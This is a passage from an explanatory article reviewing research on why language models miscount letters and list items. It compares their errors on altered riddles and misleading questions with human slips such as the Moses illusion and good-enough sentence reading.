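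Words with more tokens also tend to have more letters, so those numbers alone don't show that tokens cause the errors. Larni and colleagues also tested random strings of the same lengths as the English words. These were split into shorter tokens, averaging 1.9 characters instead of 3.2, and models measured their length more accurately than that of English words with the same number of tokens. Across all the tasks, accuracy on English and random input differed significantly in 25 of 197 comparisons, and models did better on the random input in 23 of those. If models mainly relied on having seen a word's spelling discussed, they should have done better on the English words.

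### How a count could get lost inside a model

A model that miscounts the letters in a word may never compute the right count, or it may compute it but output a different number. Datta, Marreddy and colleagues argue for the second explanation in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026). They studied twelve Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, using prompts like "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is".

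The answers 1, 2 and 3 were equally common in the prompts, so guessing would give 33%. The base models scored close to that. Qwen and Gemma almost always answered "1", while Llama's answers were spread fairly evenly over the three numbers. Scores on CharBench were much higher, at 62% to 89%. The CharBench models were mostly larger, but the balanced answers probably matter too, because with them always answering "1" does no better than guessing.

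**Probes.** For each letter of the alphabet and each layer, Datta and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict how often the letter occurs, then tested it on words that it hadn't seen in training. They applied the probes at three places in the prompt:

- At the individual tokens of a word, Qwen2.5 3B's early layers gave an accuracy above 90%.
- At the last token of the word, where the probe had to predict the count for the whole word, accuracy was above 80%.
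- At the last token of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction, accuracy was always below 80%.

The probes could recover the right count whether or not the model answered correctly. Datta and colleagues conclude that the model encodes the count but loses some of that information before producing the answer.

But the probe may be doing some of the counting. If the vector at "berry" contains information about the token's spelling, a probe trained to count r's can learn to turn that information into a number, even if the model never does so itself. Longer words also tend to contain more repeated letters, so a probe could do better than chance from word length alone.

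In *Character Information in Language Models*, Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026) checked for such shortcuts in 16 models with up to 14 billion parameters. They compared each probe with simple predictors that used only facts about the word, such as its length and which letters it contains. On ordinary counting questions, probes didn't reliably beat these predictors. The researchers could measure a count only when they chose words for which the shortcuts were useless. The models therefore seem to contain some information about counts, but 80% accuracy probably overstates how much.

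**The logit lens.** Datta and colleagues next used the logit lens to see when the models settled on a wrong answer. At each layer they calculated this gap:

gap = P(the answer the model finally gave) − P(the correct answer)

In Qwen2.5 3B, the gap grew mostly in the last two layers. Attention in the last layer added about 9 percentage points. The small networks that follow attention added about 4 points in the second-to-last layer and 8 in the last. In Llama 3.2 3B, almost all of the gap came from the small network in the last layer, which added about 7.5 points. Datta and colleagues call this suppression of the correct answer.

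That word may be too strong. They measured the gap only on prompts that the model got wrong, so it had to end up above zero. The gap also grows whenever "1" becomes more likely, even if the correct answer doesn't become less likely. The result is good evidence that the last layers push Qwen towards "1", but weaker evidence that Qwen was about to answer correctly before those layers.

**Activation patching.** The last method tests which parts of a model affect the answer by moving vectors from one run of the model into another:

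1. Run the model on "The number of a's in apple is" and save its internal vectors. The correct answer is 1.
2. Run it on "The number of p's in apple is" and measure how strongly it prefers "1" to the other numbers. The correct answer is now 2.
3. Run the second prompt again, but replace one vector with the saved one from the first prompt, and measure the preference for "1" again.

The effect of the replacement is

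restored = (preference after replacement − preference in step 2) / (preference in step 1 − preference in step 2)

A value of 1 means that this vector alone is enough to restore the first answer, and 0 means that it has no effect. Most attention heads had effects below 5%, scattered over many layers. One late head in Qwen had a negative effect of 10–15%, so inserting its output from the first prompt made the first prompt's answer less likely. No head specialized in carrying letters or counts to the end of the prompt, which may be why so little of that information gets there.

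Datta and colleagues found the same problems in their larger models and after instruction tuning, which raised accuracy only to about 40%. They conclude that more scale won't help, but a range of 2 to 9 billion parameters is too narrow to establish that.

Acharya and colleagues found a more encouraging trend in a simpler task, naming a word's last letter. They compared how well a probe could read the letter at the word itself and at the end of the question. In the smallest model, Qwen3 0.6B, the probe beat the simple predictors by 31 percentage points at the word but by only 26 at the end of the question. In the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4, the margin was 34 points at the word and 43 at the end. The improvement came from the second half of the network, where Datta and colleagues found that the count was lost. Larger models seem better at moving information about letters to where it's needed,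 though naming a letter isn't the same as counting.

### Counting whole words

If hidden spelling were the only problem, models should easily count items that are fully visible. In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, Venkatesh (2026) gave five small models the word "apple" repeated ten times, separated by spaces, and asked how often it appeared. Each "apple" was one token.

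When asked to count ten apples, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2.5 1.5B answered 8, and Llama 3.2 3B answered 14. Two larger Qwen models answered correctly. But when Venkatesh replaced one apple with a banana, those two models answered 10 and 8 instead of 9.

The format of the list made a big difference. Llama 3B counted correctly when commas, line breaks or vertical bars separated the apples. Llama 1B counted correctly when the repeated item was the digit 0 or 1 instead of a word.

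Venkatesh found that a probe could read the number of apples from Llama 1B's vectors almost perfectly. But he trained and tested it on only 13 prompts, which differed only in the number of apples. Every extra apple made the prompt one token longer, so the probe could have been reading the prompt's length instead of the number of apples.

The tests on individual layers are more informative. In Llama 1B, the logit lens showed 12 as the leading number before the small network in layer 14 and 8 after it. The change was the same for lists of 8 and 15 apples, so this network wasn't counting. But with the network switched off, the model still answered 8 for ten apples, and it answered 16 for twelve. In Llama 3B, replacing a late network's output with its average output on lists of different words helped more. The model then answered 11 for eleven apples, but it also answered 11 for ten and 13 for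 twelve.

Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026), in *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, warn against explaining all such mistakes in the same way. They gave seven larger models the same 1,300 lists of 3 to 15 items and asked for the number of items. Even on identical lists, the models made different mistakes:

| Model | Correct with common words | Correct with random strings | Typical mistake |
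|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 70% | 92% | Gives a nearby even number when the list has an odd number of items |
| Gemma 2 27B | 38% | 46% | The same |
| OLMo 2 32B | 30% | 45% | Gives one of a few middling numbers, such as 8, 9 or 11 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43% | 54% | Gives a number that is too low |

Qwen2.5 32B was right about every list of ten common words but only 5% of the lists of eleven. Splitting words into tokens seems unlikely to cause that drop. All seven models also did better on random strings than on common words, even though each string took about four times as many tokens. That doesn't rule out every problem with the input, since random strings are also easier to tell apart.

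When a model gave a wrong answer, a probe could still read the true number of items in 85–96% of cases. As with the apples, longer lists make longer prompts, so the probe may have been detecting prompt length rather than a count the model had made.

Ait Hou and colleagues then tried to correct the odd–even mistake by reversing and halving the output of one late network. This fixed about 20% of the errors in Qwen2.5 32B and 25% in Qwen2.5 14B, but only about 5% in Gemma, which makes the same kind of mistake. In Qwen2.5 32B, the change corrected 84 answers but made 182 correct answers wrong. So two models can make the same mistake for different reasons, and a repair that works in one may not work in another. The same caution applies to Datta and colleagues' results, because the late layers of Qwen and Llama behaved differently there.

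### Rebuilding words from single letters

Giving a model each letter as a separate token should make counting easier, but it might ruin the model's understanding, because models learn from text in which most common words are single tokens. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* with multiple-choice questions split into single characters. The table shows results for a set of easy science questions.

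| Model | Correct with normal tokens | Correct with single characters | Original tokens recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 97% | 93% | 97% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 96% | 93% | 54% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 89% | 53% | 70% |

Gemma and Qwen lost very little accuracy. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the models putting the letters back together into words and then working with the words.

They measured this by comparing the vector at each letter with the embedding of every token on the model's list and keeping the five best matches. They counted a token from the original question, such as "natural", as recovered in a layer if it appeared among the matches in that layer. The last column shows the share of original tokens recovered in each model's best layer.

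To test whether the model uses the recovered word or only produces it as a by-product, Yang and colleagues removed the part of each letter's vector that pointed towards that word. Accuracy fell sharply if they started in the early layers but hardly changed if they started late, presumably because the model had already used the word by then. They also stopped the letters of a word from attending to one another. This reduced the number of recovered words when they did it in the first five layers, and it lowered accuracy when they did it from an early layer onwards.

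This is strong evidence that the models use the rebuilt words, but the recovery score doesn't explain why some models lose more accuracy than others. Llama recovered more tokens than Qwen but still lost far more accuracy, perhaps partly because it recovered only about a quarter of the tokens in its early layers. Model size also matters. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the model with 1.5 billion parameters lost 25 percentage points on these questions, the one with 3 billion lost 7, and the one with 7 billion lost 2.

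Word recovery may also help explain how a model can read scrambled spelling like "yuo cna raed tihs". A misspelled word usually breaks into unfamiliar tokens, so the model has to work out the intended word from pieces. If it can do this with single letters, it can probably do it when a few of them are in the wrong place. But Yang and colleagues kept the letters in order, so their experiment doesn't show how much scrambling a model can tolerate.

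A model that silently corrects a misspelling as it reads may count the letters of the corrected word when somebody asks about the letters in the original.

### Writing it out, running code and reasoning

The simplest remedy is to have the model spell the word before it counts. Once it has written "s t r a w b e r r y", each letter is a separate token that the model can look back at. Llama 3 8B spelled 94% of single tokens correctly, but the closely related Llama 3.1 8B did little better than guessing when it had to count letters immediately. Llama 3.1 8B's errors are therefore unlikely to come only from not knowing how words are spelled, and much of the difficulty must come from using that knowledge in a single step.

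Results for lists are even clearer. When Ait Hou and colleagues told models to list the items before giving the total, Qwen2.5 32B and Gemma 2 27B got 98–100% right. OLMo 2 32B, which had been right only 30% of the time on lists of common words, also got nearly all of them right.

Code is more reliable still, if the model can run it. In Python, `"strawberry".count("r")` returns 3 because it counts characters, not tokens. The model only has to use code when it is needed and copy the word into it correctly. Copying can also go wrong, as it did when the model playing *The Gostak* typed "tunik" instead of "tunk".

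Reasoning mode lets a model spell things out, but it doesn't always help. In Larni and colleagues' length task, accuracy on words of six or more tokens was 75% with reasoning and 46% without, but this gap exaggerates the benefit because the group without reasoning included smaller models. Reasoning made almost no difference for Gemma 4 31B on the easier tasks, where the model already did very well. With reasoning, Qwen3.6 27B got worse at recognizing palindromes (words that read the same backwards), falling from 95% to 89%.

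Ait Hou and colleagues also tested a Qwen model trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. It still made the odd–even mistake and got only 45% of the lists of common words right. So a model that can reason still has to use that ability to go through the items, and it may not do so if the question looks too easy.

### Giving the model the letters

Another approach is to change what the model receives. Rabe and colleagues kept the usual tokens but added their spelling to the embeddings. Each possible byte (the unit in which computers store text, with one byte for each English letter) gets its own vector. The method adds up the vectors for the first 16 bytes of a token, after rotating each one slightly to mark its position, and averages the result with the ordinary embedding:

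new embedding = ½ (token vector + spelling vector)

They trained models with up to about 800 million parameters, with and without this change. In the largest model, the change raised accuracy from 13% to 27% at counting a given letter and from 10% to 16% at naming the letter in a given position. Neither version could spell a word backwards. Asked to reverse "wheat", for example, the models would write "wheat" again.

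The ordinary model answered "2" to the strawberry question. The model with the new embeddings correctly answered "3", but it still got almost three quarters of the counting questions wrong. These were very small models, but it seems that a model has to learn how to use a word's letters even when it has them.

The spelling also helped with ordinary text. Models without it would have needed about 8% more computation to predict text equally well. Almost all of this benefit remained when Rabe and colleagues removed the information about letter order. Which letters a token contains apparently matters much more for predicting text than their order does. That fits the ability to read scrambled words, and it may be one reason models have learned less about letter positions.

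Byte-level models drop the fixed list of tokens altogether. In *Bolmo*, Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues (2025) converted Olmo 3 7B, an existing open model, into a byte-level model with less than 1% of the training that a model normally needs. Bolmo reads text byte by byte, groups the bytes into short patches, runs the patches through the main part of the original network and turns the result back into bytes.

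On CUTE, a test of spelling and of changing letters within words, Bolmo scored 78.6% and Olmo 3 scored 56.9%. In a smaller pair of models, the scores were 60.0% and 27.5%.

However, three earlier byte-level models of similar size scored only 51–54% on CUTE, below Olmo 3. They had probably trained on much less text. Bolmo had also practised on 75 million tokens of exercises like those in CUTE, though not on the test questions. Minixhofer and colleagues trained Olmo 3 further on the same data to check whether practice explained all of Bolmo's lead over it, and Bolmo still did better. So reading bytes helps, but part of Bolmo's lead over the earlier models probably comes from practice.

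Bolmo scores close to Olmo 3 on most other tests but lower on mathematics (48.9% against 55.3%). Minixhofer and colleagues attribute most of the remaining gap to the extra training in general, not to the switch to bytes.

### The famous question and the general skill

A correct count of the r's in "strawberry" is no longer good evidence that a model can count letters. This counting question is so well known that the answer appears all over the internet, and developers may have deliberately trained their models on it. Rabe and colleagues argue that some recent models show signs of this.

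In November 2025, researchers found that the leading chatbots answered the original question correctly but that small variations still caused mistakes. Gemini failed when the researchers misspelled "strawberry" with an extra r and added a distracting remark in brackets. Other mistakes involved made-up and misspelled words. The researchers had looked for these few examples, so the examples don't show how often the models failed, but they do show that the models hadn't learned a method that works for any string of letters.

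The extra r resembles the changed word in an altered riddle. A model could miscount because the familiar answer is "3", because it corrects the spelling before counting, or because it can't count the letters of an unfamiliar string. Comparing the misspelled word with a random string of the same length would help separate these explanations, since a random string has no familiar answer and no correct spelling.

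Larni and colleagues' October 2026 results are a better guide to the general skill because they include random strings. With four worked examples in the prompt, the 2-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 gave the correct length for 70% of strings, the 9-billion version for 88% and the 27-billion version for 96%. Several models were almost always right about whether a string contained a given letter, which no single famous question could explain. But the tests didn't include counting how often a given letter appears, or the strongest commercial models.

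Locating text in a long document was still nearly impossible for these models. In the hardest task, they had to copy the characters between two numbered positions in a text of 200 to 500 words. The best model, GPT-OSS 20B, succeeded in 6.75% of cases, even with reasoning and four worked examples. The English texts averaged more than 2,000 characters, so a model would have to keep an exact count through hundreds of tokens of different lengths.

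## People also take the gist and miss the word

Many people answer "two" when asked "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the ark?", although they know the ark was Noah's. Psychologists call this the Moses illusion. The error resembles a model's mistake on an altered riddle, because the answer fits the familiar version even though the changed word is clearly visible.

These errors don't mean that people have never heard of Noah. Whether we should judge models' errors as leniently depends partly on whether models miss words under the same conditions as people.

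### Moses, Abraham and Nixon

Erickson and Mattson ran the first experiments in 1981. They showed people one question at a time and warned them that some might be impossible to answer as worded. Four contained a wrong name or word. *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* (Speckmann and Unkelbach, 2020) reports that people answered these four as if nothing were wrong 52.3% of the time, despite knowing the relevant facts.

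In a second experiment, people judged statements such as "Moses took two animals of each kind on the ark" as true or false, and the error rate fell to 26.5%. The improvement may not have come from moving the wrong name to the beginning. Büttner (2002), in *Moses and the Ark*, found that questions mislead people more than statements do, and that neither the position of the wrong word nor the length of the sentence had a reliable effect.

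The third experiment varied the name. People often accepted other biblical figures, but the illusion disappeared when Nixon took the animals on the ark. So people don't simply skip the name. They process it enough to reject an absurd one, but not always enough to tell Moses from Noah. (Accounts of the exact numbers differ. Speckmann and Unkelbach give 52.3% again for the names that worked, while Büttner lists rates of about a third.)

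Büttner also collected results from later experiments by other researchers. The table shows how often people accepted the wrong word in some of them.

| Conditions compared | First | Second |
|---|---|---|
| Closely related name / less related name | 29% | 16% |
| Emphasis on another word / on the wrong word ("It was Moses who…") | 34% | 9% |
| Another word underlined / wrong word underlined | 32% | 14% |
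| Wrong word near the end / near the beginning | 24% | 25% |
| Told to balance speed and accuracy / told to be accurate | 33% | 18% |
| Relevant facts not studied beforehand / studied beforehand | 35% | 31% |

Studying the facts just before the test hardly helped, so trouble remembering Noah isn't the main problem. Drawing attention to the wrong word helped much more.

Some of that improvement may come from general suspicion, though. When Song and Schwarz printed the questions in a hard-to-read font in *Fluency and the detection of misleading questions*, fewer people fell for the illusion, but fewer also correctly answered a normal question.

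### Do people notice the mistake and ignore it?

A polite listener might notice that the question should be about Noah and answer it anyway, much as a model might treat "Monday" as a misquotation. Reder and Kusbit tested this in 1991. They told some people to answer literally, which meant replying "can't say" to the Moses question, and others to ignore small errors and answer "two". If people normally notice the error and then ignore it, answering literally should be easier because it skips the second step. But the people answering literally were slower and made more mistakes.

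People can also read a word correctly and still overlook its meaning. In a 2001 experiment in Büttner's list, participants read each question aloud and still detected only 53–68% of the wrong words. A person can therefore say "Moses" and carry on as if it were "Noah". In the riddle experiments, a model similarly repeated that the lions hadn't eaten for three days, then treated them as dead or very weak.

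The usual explanation is partial matching. People compare a question with what they remember and accept a match that is close enough. Moses is an important figure from the same part of the Bible, and everything else in the question fits the story of the ark.

A familiar situation can have the same effect even when no particular fact is involved. In 1993, Barton and Sanford asked people where to bury the survivors of a crash. In one version of the question, 80% noticed the problem when it was a bicycle crash, but only 26% when it was a plane crash. People expect a plane crash to leave bodies to bury, so they check the word "survivors" less carefully. When another question mentioned "surviving dead", only 23% noticed.

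Warnings don't solve the problem. Speckmann and Unkelbach gave 98 students multiple-choice questions, told them that some might be unanswerable, and always included "can't say" as an option. The students still gave the tempting answer to 49% of the distorted questions. That figure probably overstates the illusion a bit, because the researchers didn't check what each student knew, and a separate group could answer only about 70% of the underlying knowledge questions. In later experiments, paying people for correct answers reduced the illusion only slightly.

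### Good-enough reading

People can also misread a sentence that contains no wrong word. After "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", many readers believe that the man hunted the deer. The grammar doesn't allow that reading, because "the deer" has to be the subject of "ran". The psychologist Fernanda Ferreira and her colleagues call this "good-enough" processing, in which readers settle on a plausible interpretation and don't always check it against the grammar.

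Paape (2026), in *What can LLMs tell us about the mechanisms behind polarity illusions*, describes a version of the theory that departs from strict compositionality. In this version, readers don't always use a word's full meaning or fully work out how the meanings combine.

Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025), in *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled*, tested people on sentences like the one about the deer. Each participant saw one sentence, one word at a time, at two words per second, and then had five seconds to answer a question. People got 95.4% of simple questions right, such as whether the deer ran into the woods, but only 37.0% of questions about the likely misreading, such as whether the man hunted the deer.

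That second number partly reflects common sense. The researchers counted "no" as correct, but the sentence doesn't say what the man was hunting, and a deer is a good guess. In *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025), the same researchers report that people got 13.3% right with the misleading sentence and 19.1% with "The deer ran into the woods while the man hunted", whose grammar isn't misleading.

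"While the boy washed the dog barked loudly" is a better test, because "the boy washed" by itself means that he washed himself. Putting the dog first in this sentence improved people's answers much more. In an earlier experiment, people asked to paraphrase such sentences often wrote that the boy washed the dog and the dog barked. They had understood the end of the sentence without giving up their first reading of the beginning.

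### Definitions and nonsense words

People can also know exactly what a word means and still apply it wrongly. The adults who could define an even number but took 798 for odd were participants in research Lupyan published in 2013. His participants also agreed that every three-sided shape is a triangle, but tended to leave out those with three unequal sides when picking out triangles. According to Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas, some people insisted, when asked, that these weren't really triangles.

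A shape that looks unlike a typical triangle is enough to cause these mistakes, whereas the Moses illusion depends on a misleading sentence. The mistakes also show that a correct definition is weak evidence that somebody will use the word correctly.

People can also get some meaning from nonsense, as models do when they translate passages full of invented words. Lupyan and Yang describe an early experiment in which children aged three to five saw pictures, such as one of hands kneading confetti in a bowl. Children who heard "sibbing" took the word for an action, while those who heard "a sib" took it for a thing that can be counted. Adults can sometimes guess the topic of a whole passage. A research assistant who saw the nonsense version of the legal passage said it reminded him of the Code of Hammurabi, a collection of ancient Babylonian laws. But recovering the full meaning seems to be beyond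 people, and Lupyan and Yang call the models' ability to do so clearly superhuman.

### Giving models the trick questions

Most direct tests of the Moses illusion on language models are old. For *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models*, Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023) wrote 50 new questions, each containing a false assumption. One was about the architect of the Sagrada Família but put the church in the wrong city. When a model gave the tempting answer, the researchers asked it separately where the church is, and counted the answer as an illusion only if the model knew.

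A late version of GPT-3 fell for 72% of the questions, while ChatGPT-4 got 88% right. Telling GPT-3 to think carefully and check for invalid assumptions raised its share of correct answers from 18% to 54%. So GPT-3 could often detect errors that it missed without this instruction.

In *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?*, Cai, Duan and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT questions from the experiment in which people read aloud. One question describes Snoopy, a comic-strip dog, as a black and white cat, and another version describes him as a mouse. The table compares how often ChatGPT and the people in the original experiment noticed such errors.

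| Wrong word | People | ChatGPT, January 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Similar, like "cat" | 53–56% | 13% |
| Less similar, like "mouse" | 64–68% | 17% |

Both did better with the less similar word, but ChatGPT missed far more errors. ChatGPT's difference of four percentage points between the words was no longer statistically significant without the questions quoted in earlier research papers. Another model, ChatGPT-3.5, got 74% right in Hagendorff and colleagues' test. The two tests used different questions and scoring, so we can't use either rate to estimate how often models miss wrong words in general.

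More recent experiments also find that similar words are easier to miss. *Pun Unintended* (2025) takes the pun "Long fairy tales have a tendency to dragon" and replaces "dragon" with "wyvern", a similar mythical creature. This ruins the joke, which depends on "dragon" sounding like "drag on". Models still often classified such sentences as puns, though they did slightly better when a random word replaced "dragon". On ordinary sentences without a pun, they were right at least about 80% of the time.

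Newer models still accept some false assumptions. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) tested several reasoning models in December 2025. The more strongly a question took a claim for granted, the more the models agreed with it, whether or not it was true. Reasoning made the models more accurate overall but also more decisive, so they gave some wrong answers with more confidence.

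A person's mistake counts as a Moses illusion only if they know the right answer. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) applies the same condition to models, counting an error as a semantic illusion only if the model can answer an equivalent question correctly without more training. It notes that few researchers have studied such errors in language models.

*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) looks for this knowledge inside Minerva-7B, a small model. The model corrected falsehoods when asked about them but sometimes accepted them when a question assumed them. It answered 29 of 125 misleading prompts incorrectly, and in 25 of those cases the researchers could read the true answer from its middle and later layers. This closely resembles how people miss the error even though they know it was Noah, but the result comes from only one model.

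### Where people and models make different mistakes

If people and models miss words for the same reasons, the same sentences should be hard for both. Amouyal and colleagues tested this with seven kinds of difficult sentence, 31 models and new groups of people. The table shows the share of correct answers for people and for GPT-5 with low and high reasoning effort.

| Example | People | GPT-5, low | GPT-5, high |
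|---|---|---|---|
| While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods. | 13% | 32% | 87% |
| The complex houses married soldiers. | 19% | 45% | 81% |
| The policeman saw the lights were off. | 30% | 45% | 92% |
| The chef hired last month worked overtime. | 42% | 65% | 94% |
| No head injury is too trivial to be ignored. | 28% | 83% | 82% |
| The man that the teacher that the student liked called sat. | 32% | 98% | 98% |
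| The banker that the barber praised climbed the mountain. | 37% | 100% | 99% |

The first four sentences lead the reader to a wrong interpretation early on. "Houses", for example, looks like a noun but is the verb. GPT-5 had trouble with these at low effort but almost none with the last two, which mainly require keeping track of several people. Human readers did badly on both kinds. Amouyal and colleagues suggest that models do better on the last two because they have a larger working memory than humans, but that they still have to discard the wrong interpretation in the first four.

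The overall rates aren't comparable, because people saw each word for less than half a second while models had the whole sentence. A person who could reread the sentence about the banker would surely do better than 37%. More reasoning fixed most of GPT-5's errors, but turning reasoning on lowered Qwen3 8B's accuracy on the sentences about hunting by 27 percentage points.

A famous example is the sentence "No head injury is too trivial to be ignored." It means that every head injury can be ignored, just as "No hill is too steep to be climbed" means that every hill can be climbed. Yet most people take it to mean that no head injury should be ignored.

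Paape studied this illusion in Pythia, a family of base models that differ in size but were trained on the same text. He had them continue phrases like "No detail is too small to be". A word like "noticed" fits the literal meaning, but people under the illusion expect one like "missed". Small models mostly chose the literal kind, and larger ones were more likely to make the human mistake.

A second illusion showed the reverse trend. People sometimes accept "The shareholders that no executives misled have ever filed a suit", although "ever" needs a negative word that applies to it and "no" applies only to the executives. Smaller Pythia models tended to make a similar mistake, but the largest didn't. So no model size reproduced the human pattern. *Can Language Models Be Tricked by Language Illusions?* (2023) likewise found no model that consistently matched people's results.

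Larger models may have learned the "missed" mistake from people. If people often write "No detail is too small to be missed" when they mean that every detail matters, a good text predictor should learn to do the same. Paape considers it possible that the phrase has become a construction with its own meaning. In that case, the model has correctly learned how people use the phrase, even if the first people to use it this way had lost track of the negations.

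### Can a shared mistake excuse a model?

*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) uses the Moses illusion to argue that failing at isolated tasks doesn't show that a model lacks an ability. This seems right. A model that misses "Monday" may still understand the word, just as a person who misses "Moses" may still understand the name. But to show that the model does understand the word, researchers need other evidence, such as correct answers when the familiar riddle isn't there to mislead it.

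Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas go further and argue that human thinking is largely pattern matching. They suggest that people manage rigorous reasoning with the help of tools such as written numbers, diagrams and language. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) uses everyday problems about cause and effect to support the comparison between people and models. When a one-word change altered the right answer, people and 46 open models failed in similar ways.

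But people and models can make similar errors for different reasons, especially when the models learned from text that people wrote. The similarity also depends on the test. People did much better than models on the altered riddles, perhaps because most of the people had never seen the originals.

It's also unclear whether models recover from these mistakes as people do. Stressing accuracy nearly halved the Moses illusion in one experiment, but people often hold on to their reading of the head injury sentence even after someone explains it. GPT-3 improved a lot when told to check the question, while Claude Sonnet 4 still failed the surgeon riddle when told to quote every premise. None of these experiments gave people and models the same wrong answer to reconsider, so we can't tell from them whether people or models are better at finding the missed word on a second reading.
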